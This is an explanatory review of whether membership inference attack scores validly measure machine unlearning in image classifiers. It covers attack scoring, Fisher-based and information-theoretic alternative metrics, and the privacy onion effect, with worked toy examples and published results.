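# Is membership inference accuracy a valid measure of machine unlearning?

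## Machine unlearning and the membership inference test

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Those examples are the forget set, and the rest of the training examples are the retain set. The test set contains examples that were not used in training.

Researchers usually test an unlearning method with a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. When the attack can no longer pick out the examples the model was meant to forget (the forget set), researchers count them as forgotten. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on which attack they used and how they scored it, and papers differ on both.

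### Why deleting the record is not enough

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) traces the field to the duties these laws place on data holders. Deleting a record is enough to erase it from a database, but erasing its influence from a neural network is harder. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2022) points out that neural networks tend to memorise information about single examples as well as learn patterns common to many, and that outsiders can sometimes detect or even extract the memorised information.

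In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two risks to the person whose data is to be forgotten. "Dataset risk" comes from the stored file, which someone could steal, and "model risk" comes from the model trained on it. Deleting the file removes dataset risk but not model risk. Most unlearning methods prolong dataset risk because they need the forget set to remove its influence, and organisations that process requests in batches may keep the data for months.

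The surest way to unlearn the forget set is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on only the retain set. The new model cannot carry information specific to the forget set because nothing in its training depended on that set, so most papers treat retraining as the standard for perfect unlearning. But retraining is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 once cost more than $100 million.

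Two training runs on the same data give different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The standard that retraining sets is therefore a distribution of models, and the definitions of unlearning compare distributions.

*Exact unlearning* yields the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data. One scheme splits the training data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. This scheme often lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data.

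*Approximate unlearning* aims to come close to the result of retraining from scratch without the forget set, using less computation. It adjusts the existing model, for instance by continuing to train on the retain set, by training on the forget set with random labels, or by using gradient ascent to raise the model's error on the forget set. None of these methods guarantees a close match to the retrained model.

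*Certified unlearning* comes with a proof that its output is statistically close to retraining. Let U be the model after unlearning, R a retrained model, and S any set of possible models. The proof establishes that, for every S,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. In words: no outcome is much likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the other way round. The parameter epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. With ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so an outcome that retraining produces 20% of the time may turn up after unlearning at most 22.1% of the time, plus δ. With both parameters at zero, the unlearning is exact. Such proofs usually rest on assumptions about the model or its training that deep networks do not meet, and attacks can serve to audit them. For most deep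 networks, then, the evidence of unlearning has to come from experiments.

### How a membership inference attack works

The membership inference attack is older than most of the unlearning literature. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced it for machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, to measure how much the models leak about their training data. In their medical example of the harm, someone who establishes that a patient's record helped to train a model associated with a disease has probably learned that the patient has the disease.

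Researchers formalise the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must then guess whether the example was in the training data.

The guess is possible mainly because of overfitting. Training lowers the model's loss on the training examples. For a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the model gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01; at 0.60, the loss is 0.51. An overfitted model does better on its training examples than on new ones, so a low loss is a sign of membership.

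In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed an exact link between overfitting and membership inference for a very crude attack, in which the attacker answers "member" whenever the classifier is right. They measured the attack's success by its *advantage*, which is the rate at which the attacker answers "member" for members minus the rate for non-members. If a classifier gets 100% of its training examples right and 92% of new ones, the attacker answers "member" for all members and for 92% of non-members. The advantage is 8 percentage points, the same as the gap in the classifier's accuracy. Overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a training procedure that generalises well and still reveals membership almost perfectly to anyone who holds a secret key.

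A better attacker has to know how low a loss must be before it points to membership, and that takes labelled examples. Shokri and colleagues obtained them from shadow models, in four steps:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several models of the same kind on parts of it. These are the shadow models.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with examples it trained on and with examples it did not, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The labels are certain, because the attacker chose the training data.
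3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs.
4. The attacker queries the target model with the example in question and passes the output to that classifier.

This attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against models trained by Google's commercial service and 74% against those trained by Amazon's, both on 10,000 retail purchase records. *ML-Leaks* (2018) later simplified the attack by replacing the set of shadow models with a single one. Training a classifier is not essential either. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that a simple threshold, which counts every example above a certain confidence as a member, is nearly as accurate as a neural network trained on shadow outputs.

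All of these are population attacks, which apply the same decision rule to every example. Per-example attacks, which fit a separate rule to each example, are stronger but require far more computation.

### Scoring the attack

Studies often use three measures of an attack's success, and an invented case shows how they differ. An attacker has ten examples, five of them members, and answers "member" whenever the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds 0.80.

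| Example | In the training data? | Confidence | Guess | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | member | yes |
| B | yes | 0.96 | member | yes |
| C | yes | 0.90 | member | yes |
| D | yes | 0.85 | member | yes |
| E | yes | 0.60 | non-member | no |
| F | no | 0.97 | member | no |
| G | no | 0.88 | member | no |
| H | no | 0.75 | non-member | yes |
| I | no | 0.70 | non-member | yes |
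| J | no | 0.50 | non-member | yes |

*Attack accuracy* is the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members. Here it is 7 out of 10, or 70%, while random guessing would give 50%. The attacker answers "member" for 80% of members and 40% of non-members, and its advantage is the difference, 40 points.

*AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. The table has 25 such pairs. Example A scores higher than all five non-members, B and C higher than four each, D higher than three and E higher than one. The member therefore scores higher in 17 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

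The *true positive rate at a low false positive rate* is the share of members the attacker identifies when only a few non-members may be mislabeled as members. If no false positives are allowed, the attacker must set the threshold above 0.97 and identifies only A, for a true positive rate of 20%. If one is allowed, the attacker identifies A, B and C, which raises the rate to 60%. Real evaluations use thousands of examples and allow a false positive rate of 1% or less.

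Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that only the last measure suits privacy, because the first two are averages. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies the membership of 0.1% of users with certainty and is no better than chance on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. Accuracy can also overstate the risk to members. On an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, a simple loss threshold reached an attack accuracy of 60%. Yet among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. It beat chance almost entirely by recognising non-members. This matters for unlearning because the right to erasure belongs to individuals, and an average can look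 safe while some of them remain exposed.

### The versions in unlearning papers

Unlearning changes the attacker's task. In the original game, the attacker distinguishes an example that was in the training set from one that was not. After unlearning, the first example was in the training set, but a procedure meant to remove its effect on the model has since been applied. That example may resemble neither an ordinary member nor an unseen example. Hayes and colleagues survey the ways papers have adapted the attack to this situation.

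One version of the test uses no shadow models. The evaluator queries the unlearned model with the retain set and the test set, trains a classifier to separate the two kinds of output, and applies it to the forget set. Because the classifier never trains on forgotten examples, it can only measure whether they look more like retained or unseen examples. If unlearning has raised their loss far above the normal range, the classifier will label them "non-member", even though they are easy to tell apart from both groups.

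Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, turned this set-up into a score that many later papers adopted under the name "MIA-efficacy". It is the share of the forget set that the classifier labels "non-member". Unlike attack accuracy, it counts only forgotten examples, so a useless classifier that labels everything "non-member" would produce a perfect score of 100%.

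This score can be surprisingly low even for a model that never saw the forget set. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed a random 10% of the training pictures from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. A model retrained without those pictures scored only 12.88%, meaning that the attack classified about 87% of them as members. This is likely because the retrained model classified about 95% of the forget set correctly, so its outputs on those unseen pictures looked much like its outputs on the retain set.

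A third version trains the classifier directly on examples from the forget set and the test set. The evaluator splits the forget set and an equally large part of the test set into halves, trains on the unlearned model's outputs for one half of each, and measures accuracy on the other halves. No real attacker would have examples already labelled "forgotten", and Hayes and colleagues call the setting idealised. Goel and colleagues defend direct use of the target model's outputs as closer to a worst-case analysis of privacy. This version can also detect over-unlearning, in which a method raises the model's loss on a forgotten example so much that the abnormally high loss reveals the removal.

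### Which score counts as success

A paper that reports an attack score also needs a target for that score, and there are three candidates. The first is the lowest possible attack success, on the reasoning that less leakage is better. The second is 50%, the level of chance. The third is the same attack's score on a retrained model.

The three targets conflict in the results that Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) report in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*. They used several methods to remove a random 1% of the training data from a CIFAR-10 classifier, and their tests included a simple attack based on the loss. AMUN trains on slightly altered copies of the forgotten images, SalUn gives the forgotten images random labels and changes only the weights most involved, and fine-tuning continues training only on the retain set. The attack's AUC was 59.99% before unlearning and 50.78% on the retrained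 model.

| Method | AUC (%) | Distance from 50 | Distance from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN | **41.65** | 8.35 | 9.13 |
| SalUn | 48.40 | **1.60** | 2.38 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.42 | 2.42 | **1.64** |

Each target picks a different winner among these three. The contest between SalUn and fine-tuning is too close to call, because SalUn's score varied by about three points between runs. The verdict on AMUN is clearer. An AUC below 50% means that forgotten examples tend to look *less* familiar to the model than unseen ones, and an attacker who notices this can reverse the guesses. The reversed attack has an AUC of 58.35%, almost what it was before any unlearning took place. By the first target AMUN is the best of the three, and by any sensible account of privacy it is the worst in this setting. (At 10% forgetting the same method came very close to the retrained model, so the failure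 is not a fixed trait.)

So "lower is better" is not a valid target for accuracy or AUC. Choosing between 50 per cent and a retrained model's score is harder. Fifty per cent is right when the forget set is a random sample, because forgotten and unseen examples then differ only in whether the model ever trained on them. But if all the forgotten pictures come from one hospital, or are unusually blurred, an attack could separate them from the test set even on a model that never trained on them. Using a retrained model's score as the target corrects for this, but retrained models vary from run to run and do not always get the best score.

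Jia and colleagues write that a higher efficacy score means less remaining information about the forget set. In the same list of metrics, they also state that an unlearned model should come close to the retrained one, and that higher is not necessarily better. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, unlearning with random labels scored 37.36%, SalUn 14.39% and the retrained model 12.88%. Random labelling did far better than SalUn if higher is better, but far worse if the retrained model is the target, since it was more than 24 points away and SalUn only 1.5. Fan and colleagues took the retrained model as the target and averaged the gap in attack score with the gaps in accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes this "average gap" as the measure that recent work uses.

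### Current practice

The metric is still widely used, and no version has replaced the others. Faraji and Papagelis (2025), in *TraceHiding*, report that a method for removing people's movement histories from a model resists membership inference. Newatia and colleagues measure the difference in attack success between the unlearned and the retrained model. Mirlach and colleagues compare their results with both 50% and retraining, and add that no set of attacks can certify that there is no leakage. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), by contrast, still treats a higher efficacy score as better, and takes 0.99 as a sign that the method has effectively removed the information. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a per-example attack.

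### The case for the metric

The best reason to use the test is that it measures a harm people can suffer. The patient in Shokri and colleagues' example cares whether a stranger with access to the model can work out that the record was in the training data, not how far apart two sets of weights are.

The test also needs only the model's outputs, so it applies to any architecture, and Goel and colleagues rate it as comparable across training procedures, unlike several other measures. Distance between weights is a poor substitute because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its behaviour. Conversely, Goel and colleagues proved that two networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and test error yet differ greatly in fairness and in robustness to manipulated inputs. Comparing whole distributions of models would be more faithful, but it requires retraining and unlearning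 many models. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), attacks that use only outputs are nearly as effective as those with access to the model's internals, because the final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership.

The third argument is theoretical. Suppose an attacker receives, with equal probability, an unlearned model or a retrained one, and must tell which it is. If the two distributions of models are identical, no attacker can be right more than half the time. If they differ, some set of models is more likely under unlearning than under retraining, and an attacker who answers "unlearned" only for that set will be right more than half the time. The best possible accuracy is ½ + d/2, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. If an optimal attacker does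 no better than 50%, then d = 0, which is the definition of exact unlearning. The formula also applies to certified unlearning, where the epsilon-delta inequality limits d to at most e^ε − 1 + δ. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no attacker can exceed about 55% accuracy.

This argument covers only what the attacker can see, so an attacker limited to outputs can establish that the outputs match but nothing about the weights. It also requires the optimal attacker, which nobody knows how to build for a deep network. Hayes and colleagues therefore object that when the attack is far from optimal, its failure reveals little about the unlearning.

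Papers sometimes include results that show how far their attack falls short. *IDSISA* (November 2026), which presents a sharding method, runs a shadow-model attack on a classifier that has unlearned one class of images, and the attack's scores on the forgotten class are close to random. *IDSISA* had first tested the attack on ordinary members and non-members, without unlearning, and it was right 62 to 63% of the time. The attack's failure on the forgotten class rules out gross leakage of the kind it can detect, but is much weaker evidence against traces that a better attack might find.

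Some unlearning requests aim to remove the effects of corrupted data, such as wrongly labelled examples that have caused a general error in the model. Even a perfect membership inference attack would not test whether this had worked. Goel and colleagues note that these attacks check for memorised examples and miss wider effects on how the model handles new inputs. A model could pass the test on every mislabelled picture and still make the error they caused when it classifies new ones.

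## An uncertainty score compared with attack success, 2022

An attack on an unlearned model can fail because the unlearning worked or because the attack was weak, and the attack score alone does not show which. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed using the model's gradients to measure directly how much information about the forget set remains. They compared this score with attack success on the same models and found faults in both measures.

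### Their objections to attacks

One objection to evaluating unlearning with membership inference is that the evaluator has to train attack models. If unlearning and evaluation together take more compute than retraining, it would have been simpler to retrain. This objection is much stronger for per-example attacks than for a simple loss threshold.

Becker and Liebig also point out that an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to unlearning. The evaluator may have chosen bad settings, fitted the attack model poorly or picked the wrong type of model. Even if every known attack fails, someone may invent a better one. This is a concern for a published model because anyone who kept a copy can try the new attack years later.

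They conclude that a failed attack is necessary for successful unlearning but not sufficient. (It is doubtful that it is even necessary, because an attack can label examples as training data for a model that was retrained without them.) They illustrate the point with a network made of feature layers, which turn a picture into a list of measurements, and a classifier layer, which turns the measurements into a label. Resetting the classifier layer to random values makes the predictions useless but doesn't change the feature layers, so the network still contains information about its training data.

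Becker and Liebig did not run this as an experiment, and checking the accuracy of a network reset in this way would reveal the problem. But they are right that outputs can lose all trace of the forget set while earlier layers still hold information about it. They also concede that attacks have the advantage of needing few assumptions.

### How they built the score

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from noise in the data. Becker and Liebig reason that a model should be less certain about examples it has forgotten. They start from the Fisher information, which measures how much information a set of data provides about a model's parameters, and reduce it to one number in three steps.

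1. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Becker and Liebig keep only the diagonal, one entry per parameter. They also replace the second derivatives in the definition with squared first derivatives, averaged over the forget set D. The entry for parameter θᵢ is then (1/|D|) · Σ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)², where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y of example x.
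2. They add up the diagonal entries. This sum is the trace.
3. They take the inverse, 1/trace, and call it the efficacy score. A lower score is meant to indicate better forgetting, with 0 as the limit.

They do not expect even a retrained model to score 0, because it can generalise from the retain set to the forget set. They also do not know the ideal score. The score can therefore rank methods but cannot show that any has succeeded.

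Computing the trace requires a separate gradient for each forgotten example. To save time, Becker and Liebig derive an upper bound on the efficacy score that needs only the gradient of the average loss, ∇L. The squared length of an average is never greater than the average of the squared lengths (a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the score is at most 1/‖∇L‖².

In an invented example, a logistic regression classifier has two weights and no other parameters, and it computes the probability p of label 1. The forget set has two examples, (1, 2) and (2, −1), both with label 1. The gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the example. The trained model gives the examples probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, so the gradients are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, −0.2). Their squared lengths are 0.05 and 0.20. The trace is the average of these, 0.125, and the efficacy score is 1/0.125 = 8. The average gradient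 is (0.25, 0), with a squared length of 0.0625, which gives a bound of 1/0.0625 = 16.

### The experiment

Becker and Liebig used small subsets of two image collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They took 100 pictures from each of the ten classes, turned them grey and trained a plain fully connected network on them, starting from 20 different random initialisations per collection. From each of the 40 trained models they removed 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 80% or all of one class, so that the smallest forget set was a single picture. They did this in three ways:

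- *Retraining* starts again from the same initial weights, without the forget set.
- *Fisher Forgetting* adds random noise to the weights, with less noise on those that matter most for the retain set. The aim is to hide the difference between the model and a retrained one.
- *Amnesiac Unlearning* needs a record of every update made during training. It subtracts each update whose batch contained a forgotten example.

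The attack was a ready-made implementation from IBM with its default settings. The measure of success was the mean probability of membership that the attack assigned to the forgotten examples. Like MIA-efficacy, this average counts only forgotten examples, so it also improves when the attack merely predicts "member" less often overall.

The mean probability fell after unlearning in every case, and removing more images lowered it further. The three successes had little in common, as the accuracy figures for the MNIST models that had unlearned a whole class show.

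| MNIST, whole class removed | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

After Fisher Forgetting, the model still classified every forgotten picture correctly. The retrained models did too when only a tenth of the class was missing, so this result would prove nothing for a small forget set. When the whole class was missing, the retrained models scored zero, because a model that never saw a class cannot name it. Becker and Liebig trace Fisher Forgetting's failure to an implementation detail that clips the values controlling the noise. The attack's success fell even though the model could still recognise the whole class, so the attack clearly does not detect everything the model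 retains.

Amnesiac Unlearning failed in the opposite way, by destroying the model. Its accuracy of 0.13 is little better than guessing among ten classes. Becker and Liebig trained on MNIST in batches of 32. If the batches are random, about 97% of them contain at least one picture from any given class, so removing a class reverses nearly all of the training. Even ten forgotten pictures affect more than a quarter of the batches, and accuracy on the retain set fell to 0.19. It stayed as high as 0.60 only when a single picture was forgotten. An attacker can learn little from a model this damaged, so a low attack score is weak evidence of forgetting unless it is corrected for the model's lost usefulness.

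The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern but add less evidence, because those models were already inaccurate before unlearning. They classified about 55% of the retain set and 26% of the test set correctly, and Amnesiac Unlearning reduced both figures to about 10% whatever the size of the forget set.

### Why they rejected their own hypotheses

Becker and Liebig tested whether unlearning always lowers the efficacy score and whether a lower score always means a less successful attack. They rejected both claims, mainly because of the results for Amnesiac Unlearning.

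When Becker and Liebig removed a single picture, the efficacy score hardly changed, and under Amnesiac Unlearning it rose above its value before unlearning. Amnesiac Unlearning lowered the score for larger forget sets, but the score rose again as more pictures were removed. They explain that subtracting more updates brings the network closer to its untrained state, and its score closer to that of an untrained network. The attack's success kept falling as more pictures were removed, so for this method a lower efficacy score went with a more successful attack, the reverse of what they found for retraining and Fisher Forgetting. Scores for single pictures ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³, though the attack gave similar results for them.

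They infer that the score suits methods that move the weights towards those of a retrained model, and that other methods may need other measures. This seriously limits the score's usefulness, because evaluators would need to know already whether a method moves the model towards retraining, which is what they want to find out.

### What the score measures

The trace is a mean squared gradient. Gradients are small on examples that a model fits well and large on those it gets wrong, so anything that makes the model worse on the forget set tends to lower the efficacy score. In the two-weight classifier, for example, both examples have a squared length of 5, so the trace is the average of 5(1 − p)² over the two.

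| State of the two-weight classifier | Probabilities of the correct label | Trace | Efficacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| Retrained without the two examples (supposed values) | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.325 | 3.1 |
| Both weights set to zero | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Trained, then both weights reversed in sign | 0.10, 0.20 | 3.625 | 0.28 |

Reversing the signs removes no information from the classifier, since reversing them again restores it. Yet if lower scores are better, it is the best unlearning method in the table, far ahead of retraining. It also scores better than the blank classifier, which contains no information. The same thing may have happened with Amnesiac Unlearning, because a partly dismantled network makes confident mistakes and has large gradients, while one closer to its untrained state is unsure.

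The problem comes partly from how Becker and Liebig's formula approximates the Fisher information. By definition, the Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, but the formula uses the true labels. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that the version with true labels is not an estimate of the Fisher information and comes close to it only if the model's predictions match the real distribution of the data. A damaged model's predictions don't match that distribution. With labels drawn from the model, the trained and the reversed classifier would both have a trace of 0.625, so the reversal would not improve the score.

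Becker and Liebig also interpret the trace in two conflicting ways, as the amount of information the parameters carry about the forget set and as the model's epistemic uncertainty about it. Unlearning should reduce the information and increase the uncertainty, so the trace cannot measure both. The score treats a large trace as good, which fits the uncertainty interpretation. If the trace measured information, a large trace would mean that unlearning had added information about the forget set.

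They cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) for the link to uncertainty, but *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* supports the opposite sign. Fisher information is large when the likelihood is sharply peaked, which means that the data determine the parameters precisely and uncertainty is low. When the likelihood is flat, many parameter values fit about equally well and uncertainty is high. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore suggest measuring uncertainty by the trace of the *inverse* Fisher information matrix, which normally shrinks as the trace of the matrix itself grows.

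The efficacy score usually fell after unlearning, as intended, probably because it behaves much like the loss, which rises when a model stops fitting the forget set. The simplest membership inference attacks also rely on the loss. If the score does behave like the loss, its agreement with the attack under retraining and Fisher Forgetting is weak confirmation, since both would be responding to the loss.

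### Measuring what stays in the inner layers

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) dismiss the Fisher-based score in one sentence because its results did not fit theoretical intuition, but they turn a version of Becker and Liebig's reset classifier into a real experiment. They designed a deliberately sham unlearning method called *head distillation*. It freezes the whole network except the last layer, then trains that layer to copy the original model's outputs, with the forgotten class masked out so that the model never chooses it. Unlike a reset classifier, the resulting model stays useful. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.22%, against 95.64% for a retrained model, and the procedure took about six seconds.

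They then ran the simple attack that trains only on retained and test images. It labelled 10.64% of the forgotten images as members on the retrained model and 2.05% after head distillation. Head distillation changed only the last layer, yet its result was closer to retraining than that of any of the five established methods in the comparison. A stronger attack on the outputs might have shown that the forgetting was fake, so the result is stronger evidence against this common form of the test than against attacks in general.

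To test what information remained in the inner layers, Jeon and colleagues gave each unlearned model a new, random last layer and trained only that layer on 2% of the original data. For several methods, including SalUn and random labelling, the models then recognised more than 82% of unseen test images from the forgotten class. A retrained model tested the same way recognised at most 41%. Features learned from the other nine classes evidently help a model recognise the tenth, so only the excess over the retrained model's score can count as evidence of retained information about the forget set.

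Their proposed measure, the information difference index (IDI), builds in this correction. It uses mutual information, which is how much the output of a layer reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. To estimate it, they freeze the network up to that layer and train fresh layers on top to tell forgotten from retained images. They add up the estimates over the layers and compute

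IDI = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained).

If the totals were 0.90 for the original model, 0.70 for the retrained one and 0.80 for the unlearned one, the IDI would be 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, so half of the excess information would remain. A value of 1 means unlearning removed none of the excess, 0 means the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and a negative value means it holds less information than the retrained one.

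| CIFAR-10, one class removed | Forgotten images labelled "member" (%) | IDI |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10.64 | 0 |
| Head distillation | 2.05 | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 0.01 | 0.936 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.17 | 0.671 |
| SCRUB | 19.73 | −0.056 |
| COLA | 12.64 | 0.010 |

SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, first rearranges the internal features and then retunes the whole network. SCRUB is slightly further from retraining than head distillation is when measured by the attack, but the two are at opposite ends when measured by the IDI.

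The IDI improves on the efficacy score because its target is a retrained model rather than the lowest possible value, so overshooting produces a negative score. A network with random weights scores −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. However, in the longer 2024 version of the paper, Jeon and colleagues warn against using the IDI alone, because a low value may reflect a general loss of information. For example, one method that retrains only the last layers scored a near-perfect −0.051 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, but its accuracy on the retain set was 72%, compared with 89% for the retrained model.

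The index also requires a retrained model, and practitioners hope to avoid retraining. Jeon and colleagues suggest substituting any reasonable unlearned model. This keeps the ranking of methods the same but moves the zero point. SCRUB's score, for example, changes from −0.056 to 0.217 when the reference is a partly retrained network. They report that computing the index takes 40 to 50 minutes for a large network on CIFAR-100, and under five minutes for a smaller one if the evaluator examines only the later layers.

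Jeon and colleagues tried a membership inference attack that uses the activations of a model's inner layers. On CIFAR-10 it identified 99.98% of the forget set on the original model and 94.89% on the retrained one, which leaves little room to rank unlearned models between them. On CIFAR-100 its success was about 53% on the original model, the retrained model and even a random network.

### Larger tests and their limits

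Later studies found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compared models by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Every unlearned model resembled the original more than it resembled the retrained one. Changing only the last layer gave nearly the same accuracy as applying the unlearning methods to the whole network. A few methods, including SalUn, produced models that resembled neither, because they had destroyed the features.

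In a similar test, *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) reported an IDI of 0.867 for COLA, which had scored 0.040 when Jeon and colleagues removed only five ImageNet classes. A good result on a small test evidently need not carry over. Lee, Kim and Kim's own method, which applies unlearning at several depths of the network, scored 0.051. But they also count lower similarity to the original model as better, which repeats the "lower is better" mistake from attack scores. The retrained model's similarity to the original was 86%. Their method overshot this by a wide margin, at 39%, while COLA was much closer, at 89%.

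Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to show that the forgotten knowledge can be reactivated. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity down into separate features, to find the features that mark one class. They then pushed those features in the unlearned model past their values in the original. For example, a feature at 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original would be set to 10. On CIFAR-10, doing this at one or more layers made the models from eight of the twelve unlearning methods tested recognise more than 80% of the forgotten class again.

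One of the eight was retraining, at 96 to nearly 100%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since their "retrained" model started from a network already trained on millions of other pictures. That is plausible, but the procedure also injects features from the original model at many times their normal strength, and the recovered knowledge may come from those features. The one method that stayed at 0% had reset some of its layers, which could have deleted the knowledge or only left the model unable to use the injected features. Because retraining fails this test so badly, the test cannot be used to judge unlearning until further work separates these explanations.

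Nearly all of this evidence comes from removing whole classes. A network that can still tell birds from lorries has kept general knowledge, but this does not reveal whether a particular photograph was in its training data. Jeon and colleagues also removed randomly chosen images, and head distillation again gave an attack result close to that of retraining (77.47% labelled "member", against 75.12%), with an IDI of 1.000. But for random images, the IDI measures how well the features predict each image's class, not whether the model trained on it. Replacing a model's last layer also requires a copy of the model, so someone who can only query it cannot do this.

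Two studies come closer to assessing individual examples. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that in a CIFAR-10 test, the unlearned model could still recognise more than 8% of the forgotten images after imperceptibly small random changes to them. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) argues that such leftover information can help an attacker infer membership, so matching a retrained model's outputs is not enough to protect the people whose data was removed.

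## How the rest of the training data changes the verdict

Whether an attack can detect an example depends partly on the other examples in the training data, so an example that passes the test today may fail it after other people withdraw their data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how large this effect can be.

### Removing the most exposed examples

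They used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), a strong per-example attack. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the example and some without it, and records each model's confidence on that example. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the example and another to the rest, and checks which curve better fits the target model's confidence.

The experiment had three steps:

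1. Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and measured how often the attack was right about each image.
2. They removed the 5,000 images that were easiest to attack. These were mostly outliers, such as atypical or mislabelled pictures.
3. They trained new models on the remaining 45,000 images and ran the attack again.

They compared true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

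| Images attacked | Data the models came from | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed | All 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Only those 45,000 | 0.6% |

Removing the 5,000 images would have cut the attack's success to a fifteenth of its original level if the other images had stayed as hard to identify as before. Success fell only to two fifths of the original level, because the remaining images became about six times as easy to identify. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, since removing one layer of exposed examples exposes another, and they also found it on CIFAR-100.

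They also tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10. Measurement noise was negligible, since two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Duplicates did not explain the effect either, because it persisted after they removed 5,275 near-copies.

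Another possible explanation was that a model has limited room to memorise, so removing some outliers frees room for others. The researchers tested this by filling the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100. These should have taken up the freed room, but the other images stayed exposed to membership inference.

### Why safe examples become exposed

A membership inference attack works when a model trained on an example behaves differently on it from a model trained without it. Similar examples in the training data can reduce that difference. Suppose a training set contains an unusual photograph of a white cat in snow and a few others like it. A model trained on all of them gives the first photograph's correct label a probability of 0.97. A model trained on all but the first gives it 0.96, because it learned nearly the same thing from the others. If the others are removed from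 both training sets, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.40, which would make the attack easy.

Carlini and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating which images did most to hide each target from the attack. They then removed only the 25 most influential images for each target and measured the attack's advantage again.

| Ten target images | Average advantage before | After removing 25 images |
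|---|---|---|
| Those most affected by the original removal | 42 points | 64 points |
| Chosen at random | 34 points | 42 points |
| Initially safe (advantage below 2 points) | 2 points | 14 points |

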